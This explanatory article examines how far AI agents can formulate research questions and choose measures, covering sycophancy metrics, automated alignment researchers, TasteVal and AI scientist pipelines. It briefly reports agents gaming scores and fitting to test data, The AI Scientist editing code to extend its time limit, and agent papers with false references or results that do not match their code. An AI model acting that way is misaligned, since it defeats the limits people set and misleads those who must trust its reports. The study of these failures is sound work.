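# Whether AI systems can take over problem formulation and operationalization in research

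## How a vague aim becomes a checkable objective

Problem formulation means turning a vague aim into a definite question that research could answer. It goes together with operationalization, which means choosing observable measurements to represent the concept being studied. A company that wants an honest chatbot, or a ministry that wants to know whether its school meals programme "works", has an aim but nothing testable yet. Somebody has to decide how to measure honesty or success, and what level would be enough.

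This work has drawn attention in artificial intelligence because language models, systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, have become so good at reaching the objectives people set that designing the evaluation is becoming the bottleneck. An objective here means a stated goal together with its standard of success. Many of these models now run as agents, acting over many steps with tools such as search and code execution. An agent can hold a thousand test conversations overnight, but that does not show it can work out which conversations are worth holding or what to count in them.

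### The steps

Research starts with a question, usually about a construct, which is a concept such as honesty or intelligence that nobody can observe directly. Researchers therefore have to define the construct, including what falls outside it, and then choose how to measure it. Each measure is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the construct, and can fail to track it. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is meant to capture.

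After choosing measures, the researcher writes criteria for success. Sometimes a metric, a number that scores results against the objective, is enough. If a program can compute an agreed metric automatically, the task is outcome-gradable. Essays and research plans are rarely outcome-gradable, and graders often check them against a rubric, a list of criteria. The grader may be a person or a model judge, a language model that grades the output of people or other models.

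The last step is revision, which often sends the researcher back to the start. When results look odd, the researcher has to decide whether they are a real finding or the product of a bad measure. Revision matters more when people begin to optimize for the measure, because a measure tends to become a worse guide once someone makes it a target. This is known as Goodhart's law, and the usual example is schools that teach to the test.

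Researchers do these steps unevenly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, standard tests for comparing language models, in *Measuring what Matters*. They broke each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Of the articles reviewed, 78.2% defined their phenomenon, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence of construct validity. These percentages are rough because reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately. Still, the benchmarks had appeared at leading conferences, so the human standard a model would have to match is not especially high.

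### An invented example: does this chatbot flatter its users?

The figures in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know which of two chatbots flatters its users more, and defines flattery as giving way to the user at the expense of the truth. The researcher asks each chatbot 200 factual questions and responds to every correct answer with a scripted objection. Chatbot A gets 150 questions right and abandons 45 of those answers, or 30%. Chatbot B gets 160 right and abandons 24, or 15%. A colleague thinks flattery is undeserved praise, and so gives each chatbot 100 weak essays to comment on.

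| Measure | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned after an objection | 45 of 150 (30%) | 24 of 160 (15%) |
| Weak essays praised | 20 of 100 (20%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |

A is more flattering than B when measured by the share of abandoned answers, but less flattering when measured by the share of praised essays. More data would make the percentages more exact but might not resolve the disagreement.

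Merging the two rates into a single score requires choosing how much weight each gets. If abandoned answers get a weight of *w* and praised essays get 1 − *w*, then A scores 30*w* + 20(1 − *w*) and B scores 15*w* + 55(1 − *w*). The scores are equal at *w* = 0.7. A is worse above that weight, and B is worse below it. The choice of weight can't be derived from this calculation, because it depends on whom the researcher is worried about, perhaps a patient who talks a medical chatbot out of a correct dose or a student who never learns that the essay is poor.

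Each rate also depends on smaller choices. The 30% leaves out the 50 questions that A got wrong, because a chatbot that drops a wrong answer after an objection may be doing the right thing. Dividing by all 200 questions lowers the figure to 22.5%. It is also unclear whether abandoned answers show flattery. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy, the research term for flattery and excessive agreement, and notes that the "Are you sure?" test does not distinguish sycophancy from an ordinary lack of robustness. None of the evaluations in the review explicitly measured how people perceive the behaviour.

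The wording of a user's objection can matter more than one would guess. SycEval, a published sycophancy benchmark, reported that models give in more often when the user objects before the answer than after it. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that at the two mildest strengths of objection, the early script also named a rival answer and the late one did not. They wrote a late objection that names an answer and tested it on three small open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's assertion by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both scripts named one, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five combinations of model and task format. SycEval tested commercial models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to its results. Its scripts still have the mismatch,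 which readers can't see in the headline figures because those pool all the strengths of objection.

Someone must decide how much praise a weak essay deserves. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) subtract the praise a situation warrants from the praise in the reply, and count any negative result as zero. The warranted amount rises with the quality of the user's contribution and falls with the ability expected of that user, so "great job" for a simple sum suits a five-year-old but not an engineer. They fitted this formula to their own labels and state that no value-free threshold for "excessive" exists. Two experienced schoolteachers, given only a definition of praise, agreed moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and somewhat less with the researchers (0.45).

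The same experiment tested GPT-5.4 as a judge. Given one reply that the teachers had marked as excessive and one that they had not, GPT-5.4 would rank the pair correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 84% for the fitted formula. Using a general-purpose model therefore did not remove the need to define "excessive". The formula did better largely because people had already partly defined it.

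The reversal between A and B is hypothetical but quite possible. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that agreement with false claims and praise for the user lie along separate directions in the internal activations of several open-weight models. By adding a multiple of one direction while the model ran, they could increase one behaviour and leave the other nearly unchanged. So a developer might well train a chatbot to stand by its answers without making it any less effusive. Researchers also use the word "sycophancy" for all of these behaviours. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that it has no consistent definition in the literature and covers agreement with falsehoods, excessive praise and the withholding of corrective feedback.

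The researcher in the example now has to revise. One option is to split the construct in two and report both rates. Another is to ask people what they count as flattery, roughly as Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) did in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. They used dictionary definitions and earlier research to draw up nine facets of sycophancy, with 30 statements about a chatbot's behaviour, and had participants rate conversations against the statements. Three studies with 877 people reduced the list to eight statements in three facets: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.

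Factor analysis, a method that groups statements people tend to rate alike, guided many of the cuts. The researchers also used their judgment. After the first study, they kept eight statements for their statistical properties and restored eight others they believed were theoretically important. They also dropped the statements about authenticity, which had disrupted the reliability calculations, even though some of the dictionary definitions they began with mention insincerity. The finished scale is more reliable than the first draft, but it measures something slightly different from the word's dictionary meaning.

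### Where the ideas come from

The same argument arose earlier in physics, where Bridgman (1927) held in *The Logic of Modern Physics* that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations used to measure it. On this view, length is whatever the procedure for measuring length yields. Bridgman drew on Einstein's work on simultaneity. Physicists had assumed that two events either were or were not simultaneous, until Einstein asked how an observer would establish it and found that the answer depended on the observer's own motion. To avoid ambiguity, Bridgman also required a unique set of operations for each concept. The two colleagues with their chatbots would then be using two concepts with the same name, and would have nothing to disagree about. This position, called operationalism, at first found many advocates among practising physicists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of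 Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009).

Defining a concept by a single measurement was too strict for psychology. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) observed that a theorist of hunger will not accept "hours since feeding" as the meaning of hunger, because an animal's energy expenditure matters too. They treated a construct as a postulated attribute that shows itself in many ways, so confidence in a test of it grows as different kinds of evidence accumulate. Suppose that scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they learn they have failed an exam. The scores can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what the test measures. Claiming that it measures proneness to anxiety requires interpretation, since it might measure academic ambition instead. The anxiety interpretation becomes more plausible if the scores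 also track other people's ratings of tenseness and have almost no relation to social class or vocational aims.

Researchers now call the two halves of this reasoning convergent and discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies them to AI benchmarks. If several tests of mathematical reasoning measure the same ability, their scores should correlate, and the pattern of correlations should distinguish that ability from others.

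A measure can also become better than the standard that first justified it. People once judged temperature by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with their judgments. It then turned out to be more regular than touch, and a theory of heat explained why. Cronbach and Meehl thought this was a legitimate way to improve a concept. Cases like the two chatbots are harder to resolve. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that when two tests of the same construct fail to correlate as expected, there is no way to know whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the formulation of the construct.

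Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, thought a machine could do this kind of work. A well-structured problem has, among other things, a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way of applying it. Designing a house has neither at the outset. The client supplies a budget and a number of rooms, and the architect discovers the remaining requirements along the way. Thinking about the heating system, for example, brings to mind a target indoor temperature and the coldest weather to expect. At any given moment the architect is solving a small, well-structured problem, while the design as a whole stays ill structured. Simon concluded that problems become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver, and that a machine could prepare them using known methods, namely ordinary problem solving and a memory that keeps retrieving new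 requirements.

This account explains where requirements come from better than it explains which should take priority when they conflict. In another of his examples, the design of a battleship, about fourteen departments work out the conflicts at round-table conferences and a board approves the result.

In their 1976 book *The Creative Vision*, the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi gave a higher standing to what they called problem finding. Keith Sawyer, a former doctoral student of Csikszentmihalyi's, describes their main study in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*. Each of 31 art students had an hour to choose from 27 objects, arrange them and draw a still life. About half settled on an arrangement quickly. The others kept handling and rearranging the objects, some for as long as 50 minutes, and art critics found these explorers' work more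 original. The researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation. The explorers had done far better as artists, and eight of the 11 students who had explored least had left art altogether.

The study's sample is small, and it cannot show that exploring caused the success. Critics' opinions and gallery shows are also only proxies for creativity. But the study did quantify problem finding, and Csikszentmihalyi's description of it as "a faculty of a different order" directly contradicts Simon. If Simon was right, machines should be able to handle formulation with the same methods they use on other problems, whereas on Csikszentmihalyi's view, skill at solving problems is weak evidence of skill at posing them.

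### Three degrees of takeover

The smallest role a model can take in this work is to suggest options for a person to choose from. Rehani and colleagues used ChatGPT this way to help generate and word their statements, which they then refined over many rounds. In the chatbot example, a model might list ten possible meanings of flattery and leave the choice to the researcher.

At the next degree, the model would draft the definition, the 200 questions, the wording of the objection and the threshold for praise, and the researcher would approve the draft or send it back. *Towards AI Agents Supported Research Problem Formulation* (Pereira, Mendez and Baldassarre, 2025) sketches a similar process for software engineering. An agent drafts a problem statement, including the practical problem, the evidence and the research questions, and researchers and practitioners revise it in a workshop. Later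 the agent recommends whether to continue, change course or stop, and the team decides. The paper presents this as a scenario and does not test it on a real project.

At the highest degree, the model chooses a definition of flattery, runs the conversations and reports 30%, and no one reviews its choices before the figure is used.

These degrees describe what people permit, which can differ widely from what a model can do. A cautious laboratory may let a very capable model only make suggestions, while a hurried team may let a weak one decide because nobody has time to check. Approval can also mean very little, depending on what the approver sees. The mismatch that Gupta and colleagues found in SycEval was in a few words of a script, so an approver might have caught it by reading both versions side by side but could not have caught it from the table of results alone.

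## What models achieve when people supply the objective

Most tests of automated research give AI agents a question and a metric chosen by people, then measure how well the agents propose methods, run experiments and improve on the results. Three studies from 2026 compared agents with human researchers under these conditions. Two came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and dealt with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. The third tested how efficiently models choose machine-learning experiments.

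### A strong model with a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude agents an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision. The aim is to train a strong model well using only supervision from a weaker model that makes mistakes. People may face the same difficulty if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Both models in the experiment were small. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the strong student had four billion. The two models' main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

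The researchers scored each method by its performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (result − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The result is the student's test score after training with the method, and the ceiling is the same student's score after training on correct labels. In an invented example, the teacher judges 60% of the pairs correctly and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the student to 64.6% recovers 4.6 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, for a PGR of 0.23, while one that brings it to 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

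Two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of no more than 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 combined agent-hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a summary of the study, puts the cost of model usage and training at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

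Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment. It could train models, send predictions to a server that returned a PGR, and share code and findings with the other agents. The researchers did not prescribe a workflow, because in their trials a fixed one had made the agents do worse. One method the agents found, with a PGR of 0.75, trains the student on only half of the teacher's labels. It favours labels that match those of examples with similar internal representations in the student. Wen and colleagues called this idea "alien", though they could understand it.

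The comparison with people is somewhat uneven. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could devise new ones and request a score as often as they liked. Every score came from the test data, so the agents could partly fit their methods to the test, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents also raised their scores in unintended ways that none of the authors had predicted.

The researchers tested whether two of the ideas also worked on mathematics and coding datasets, where the task was to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best idea worked on both datasets. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the untrained student model's predictions, which were much weaker for code.

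In a trial at production scale, using Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training systems, a method that had scored 0.78 in the original setting brought an improvement of only half a point, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the larger model, since they tried only one way of getting it to choose between replies. It is therefore unclear whether the method itself fails at that scale.

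The researchers had assigned each of the agents that reached 0.97 a different, loosely worded research direction. Nine agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They improved more slowly and finished with lower scores. The researchers also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but those ideas clustered in much the same way.

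Wen and colleagues concluded that automated research is already practical on problems whose outcomes can be graded. They think designing evaluations is replacing proposing and executing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. Researchers would need to find metrics that agents can "reliably hill-climb without overfitting", meaning that a method developed by raising the score step by step should also work on new data.

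### Ten alignment failures

A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), extended the approach to behaviours that AI developers already try to train out of their models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small open-weight models to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The rules forbade the agents to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

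The researchers had defined each failure in advance. They defined sycophancy, for example, as "caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding the truth", which is only one of the things the two colleagues in the chatbot example might have meant. For each failure, the researchers also chose three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on and kept another hidden from them.

A method's score on each benchmark is the share it closes of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. This rewards agents for improving on every benchmark. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%. A method that makes no progress on any one benchmark scores zero overall.

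According to the figures in Chen and colleagues, the best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. Reward hacking is when a model exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. On the benchmark the agents had not seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

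The low figure for sycophancy, 26%, partly reflects the researchers' scoring rule. They took the geometric mean of three benchmarks, which is lower than an ordinary average when results are uneven, and the agents had reduced some forms of sycophancy far more than others. The winning method closed about 68% of the gap on a benchmark of feedback to users and 33% on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social sycophancy. The overall figure therefore implies less than 10% on the third benchmark, which covers answers to questions. An ordinary average would have been roughly 36%.

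For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. All had at least a year of technical AI safety experience and had written a paper on one or more of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea, and the study team implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9). On jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea. The margin was much smaller on deception, where Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

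The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing a score, so they could not improve them. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts per failure, some of which will have scored well by luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

Starting from human ideas did not help the agents. In 30 new runs that each began from one human idea, they reached scores similar to those in another 30 where they chose their own direction. Giving five different human ideas to five agents working on jailbreaks did not help either, because the agents soon converged on one family of methods.

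This seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong study, in which assigned directions helped. The later agents ran on a newer model, however, and all of them could read a survey of published methods that other agents had compiled beforehand, so they had plenty of human ideas to draw on whether or not they received an extra one. Chen and colleagues say that the experiment does not test whether human ideas help at all. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both, at their core, trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

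The choice of benchmarks clearly affected the results. The researchers gave one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the data a model reads. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks the team had not seen, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other, where the model had become worse. The agents could not have detected this from the score they were trying to improve.

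When agents worked on ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers also rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests more often. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 but failed this check, and the best one that passed reached 21.6. Without the check, the winner would have been a method that made the model noticeably less helpful.

The check on general capability in the main experiments was looser. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten reported methods, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These drops passed the check because, with only 200 prompts, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, which is enough to rule out a collapse in ability but not a moderate loss.

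In a trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap on Petri, an auditing tool in which one model holds adversarial conversations with another and a model judge grades them. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the Petri score itself, and the score covers only the ten failures, so the small difference is weak evidence that the two versions of Opus 4.8 are about equally well aligned in general.

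### TasteVal and the meaning of taste

The agents in both Anthropic studies did their own programming, so their scores reflect both the quality of their ideas and their engineering skill. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to separate the two in *TasteVal*, which studies research taste, meaning judgment about which problems to pursue, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. They set the research problem themselves and tested only the choice and interpretation of experiments.

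The model under test acts as the Researcher and describes each experiment in words. A separate agent, the Coder, programs and runs it, then reports the results without interpreting them. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, whether the Researcher is a model or a person. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder sends it back to the Researcher so that it doesn't make research decisions itself. The Researcher has 40 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for training AI models, and sees a validation score after each submission. The score that counts comes from a separate test set that the Researcher never sees.

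All eight tasks are in machine learning. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that models cannot train on the solutions, but they published the instructions for a ninth task that they did not use. That task provides about 5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from web pages in nine languages, and the goal is to select the best 500 million for training a small model. The instructions specify the measure of prediction error, the weight of each language and even which edits to the text are allowed.

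The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and computing budget as the models, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing time two Researchers need to reach the same score. Two runs rarely end on the same score, so the comparison uses the final score of the weaker run. If the expert finishes after 40 hours with a score that the model reached after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes after 40 hours with a score that the expert reached after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean over six runs per task and then over the tasks. For models far from the human level, they first compare against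 an older or newer model and then convert the result.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost an average of $282, against $9,123 for the experts' runs. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored above 1, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better than the experts. The multiplier for the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that.

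Final scores show no such acceleration. On a scale where 0 is the score of a deliberately simple solution and 1 is the expert's final score, Opus 5.5 reached 1.14. This measure has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant break. The interval on the doubling time is wide (8.4 to 29.8 months), so some acceleration may have gone undetected.

The two measures can diverge because progress on a task usually slows as the easy gains run out. Suppose an expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and needs another 20 to reach 1.00. A model that reaches 1.00 after 20 hours gets a multiplier of 2, even if its final score is only 1.05. Near the human level, a small advantage in quality can therefore appear as a large advantage in speed. The time saved would matter to a laboratory short of chips, but it does not mean that the model's results are twice as good.

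Machine-learning researchers David Pfau and Dylan Hadfield-Menell objected that the benchmark measures metric optimization, not taste. Much of the design supports this objection. Every task has a reliable score that takes only minutes to compute, and a Researcher can do well without asking whether the score is worth raising.

Jaffe and Sherburn concede part of this in the paper, saying that they measure the "experimental component" of taste, which leaves out picking problems worth solving. Their usage has a precedent in *TastyBench* (2025), where Mahajan and colleagues use "tactical taste" to mean choosing how to approach a problem, including designing experiments and interpreting ambiguous results. By that definition, TasteVal does measure a kind of taste. But tactical taste also includes operationalizing the relevant variables, and Jaffe and Sherburn had already done most of that when they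 wrote the scoring code.

The best evidence on this point comes from a smaller experiment in the same paper, in which Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks so that the Researcher knew a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had been able to see the metric, so the lower figures probably understate how well the models would compare with people who couldn't see it either.

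Without the metric, the models built their own evaluation set in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often assembled one from public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden test would be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the real score poorly. The newer model was thus better at constructing a proxy, though somebody else had already set the target.

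The transcripts also show a weakness in how Fable 5.1 drew conclusions. It rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much the score varied between identical experiments, and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Originality did not distinguish the models from the people. A model labelled 540 of the models' submissions by novelty and found no component that was missing from the existing literature, and it found none in the human submissions either. Most of the human submissions combined known components, so the tasks may not have required invention.

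Wen and colleagues question whether taste is needed. They argue that if results are the only test of a research direction, trying a diverse set of directions might do as well as choosing carefully. That is plausible for experiments that cost a few dollars and return a score the same day, but much less plausible when one attempt takes months or when nobody has agreed on what a good result would be.

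The dispute over the word matters because forecasters use estimates of research taste to predict how fast AI will improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, its median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the ability to choose problems grows as fast as the ability to choose experiments, and TasteVal does not test that assumption.

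### What people had supplied

In all three studies people had completed most of the steps from vague aim to checkable objective before any agent started work.

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Jaffe and Sherburn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How to train a strong model with a weak teacher | How to reduce a specific bad behaviour in a given model | How to get the best result on a fixed machine-learning task |
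| Data | Datasets of chat replies, with the correct labels withheld | Benchmarks for scoring; agents built their own training data | Training and validation sets |
| Metric | Performance gap recovered | Geometric mean of the gap closed, plus a capability check | A score specific to each task |
| Held-out test | Separate chat data, then mathematics and coding datasets | One unseen benchmark per failure, then Petri audits | A hidden test set for each task |

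The table does not show the work people did to prepare each entry. Wen and colleagues balanced the true and false labels at every difficulty level of their coding data, so that a model could not score well by judging difficulty alone. Chen and colleagues read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before including it. They excluded benchmarks on which the untrained model scored above 0.9, because there was too little left to improve, or below 0.05, because the model might lack the underlying ability. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each TasteVal task took about 30 hours to design and build, which included having a person try to cheat on the task and then try to solve it honestly.

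Chen and colleagues propose a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They also point out that this would not work for failures too new or too rare for anyone to have written a benchmark, because the agents would have no score to improve.

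## Who sets the question and the criteria in AI scientist pipelines

An AI scientist pipeline is a system of agents that goes from a research idea to an experiment and a written paper. Unlike Anthropic's automated researchers, it usually starts without a score to improve. It has to come up with a hypothesis and often choose the measures that will test it. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) describes the field's aim as "end-to-end autonomous discovery" and divides the work into six stages, from literature review to paper generation. How much of the problem formulation a pipeline takes over depends on what people put into the prompts, code and reviewing rules before a run begins.

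### How The AI Scientist gets to its first experiment

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with academic researchers, first appeared in a 2024 preprint. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that runs machine learning experiments in two modes. In the template mode, people write the starting code. In the open-ended mode, the system writes its own code and has more freedom in what it studies.

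A template is a working program that trains a small model by a popular method. The supplement to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* includes one that applies an image-generation method to four simple sets of points, among them a circle and the outline of a dinosaur. The program records the training time, the prediction error, the time needed to generate samples, and an estimate of how far the generated points differ from the real ones. People have therefore chosen the topic, the data and four measures before the AI system proposes any ideas.

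The developers then prompt a language model to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student" and to propose an idea that it can test with this code and no other data. Each proposal has a title, an outline of the experiment, and the model's own ratings, from 1 to 10, of the idea's interestingness, feasibility and novelty.

One run was about grokking, in which a model suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has memorized its training examples. It began from a seed idea about batch size, the number of examples a model processes at a time. The model generated the next five ideas, which were about network size, the training algorithm, biased data, added noise and attention patterns. All five are specific enough to test, but each varies one factor in a phenomenon that people had already chosen. The model rated all five at 8 or 9 for interestingness, so its scores were little help in deciding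 which to pursue.

To check novelty, the model writes queries for Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and reads the abstracts of the top ten results. It has up to ten rounds to decide whether any paper overlaps significantly with its idea. This check only tests whether somebody has already done the work, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes misses earlier papers.

In the open-ended mode, people supply a broad theme, a list of ten example datasets and an instruction to propose only what an academic laboratory could afford. The model must search the literature at least once before it writes something like the abstract of a grant proposal, with a hypothesis, planned experiments and possible weaknesses. Immediately afterwards, a language model defines the metrics. This step transfers operationalization to a model, because in the template mode most of the measures were already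 in the code.

The experiments go through four stages: a first working version, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. In the supplement, tuning ends when the system's code beats a baseline on the metrics the model defined. The main text instead requires that training has stabilized and that the code runs on at least two datasets. Under the supplement's rule, a badly chosen metric could let a poor experiment through, and neither rule requires checking that the metric still represents the concept in the hypothesis.

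The last two stages end when the computing budget runs out, so the people who set the budget decide when the research is finished. But when experiments ran too long, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Finally, a language model called the Automated Reviewer grades the paper. It follows the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, writes five reviews and combines them into a verdict. Lu and colleagues tested it on papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, and measured its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers. It scored 66% on papers from 2025, which it could not have seen in training. Human committees agreed with each other at the same rate when they independently judged the same NeurIPS submissions.

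However, the Automated Reviewer and the human committee made opposite kinds of errors. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while a second human committee accepted only 17% of those that the first had rejected. The papers came from different conferences, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the Automated Reviewer is fairly lenient. The Automated Reviewer also applies criteria that a human community wrote, and its only input is the finished manuscript.

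### One paper accepted out of three

Lu and colleagues submitted three papers from the open-ended mode to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organizers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI system but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the workshop's threshold, while the other two scored below it. Lu and colleagues withdrew the higher-scoring paper, as they had planned to do with any AI-generated paper, but the organizers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise.

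The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At a 70% acceptance rate, the chance that at least one of three papers is accepted would be about 97% (1 − 0.3³). One acceptance in three is below the workshop's average, but three papers are too few to show that the system does worse than typical authors. The researchers' own reviewers concluded that none of the three met the main conference's standard.

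People also did part of the formulation. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited work on the limitations and failures of deep learning, and the researchers put this theme in the prompt. The theme suited an automated system well because a failed idea can still make a publishable paper there, and the accepted paper reported a negative result.

The researchers also selected the most promising outputs by hand at every stage. They chose papers whose idea fitted the workshop, whose code implemented it correctly, and whose formatting was correct. They did not edit the papers, and they point out that without this selection the system would have produced the same papers along with others, at greater cost. But somebody would still have had to pick three from the larger pool, and judging whether an idea fits a theme means judging the question itself.

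The accepted paper had a problem that the workshop's reviewers did not report. The paper's question was whether a penalty during training helps a network handle new combinations of familiar arithmetic operations. When the researchers examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set, because the code had drawn both sets at random without checking for duplicates. A network could do well on those examples by remembering them, so the test was a poor measure of its ability to handle new combinations. The reviewers did notice a weakness in the formulation, and asked for a clearer reason why the penalty should help.

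After watching the system work, Lu and colleagues concluded that it lacks the "taste" to tell whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery. They also found that it often produces similar ideas in different runs. However, one of its ideas closely resembled one that a human team later carried out better and developed into a journal article.

### Three agents with the same topics

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler setup. Its framework, ResearchArena, gives a general-purpose agent a topic and lets it do everything from the idea to the paper. The researchers tested Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code running Kimi K2.5. Newer versions have since replaced all three models. The researchers chose 13 computer science topics, such as operating system design and privacy in machine learning. Each agent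 made three attempts at each topic, producing 117 papers in total.

People also wrote short guidelines for each stage. An agent had to state a testable hypothesis and what would confirm or refute it, use standard metrics, and compare its method with at least two others. The agent chose the hypothesis and the metrics and datasets to test it.

The three agents were given the same topics and weren't told what kind of research to do, but the choice of model had a large influence on the kinds of questions they asked. Codex wrote empirical studies 87% of the time, often with a question as the title. Kimi Code proposed a new method in 79% of its papers, and Claude Code divided its work almost evenly between the two. All three wrote their experiments in Python or shell scripts, even for operating systems, where researchers would more naturally use C or C++.

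Zhang and colleagues first scored the papers with an automated reviewer that reads only the manuscript. Then all three agents reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs, and the researchers audited each one by hand.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone (0 to 10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score when reviewers also saw code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
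| Papers that did not match their own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that departed from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |
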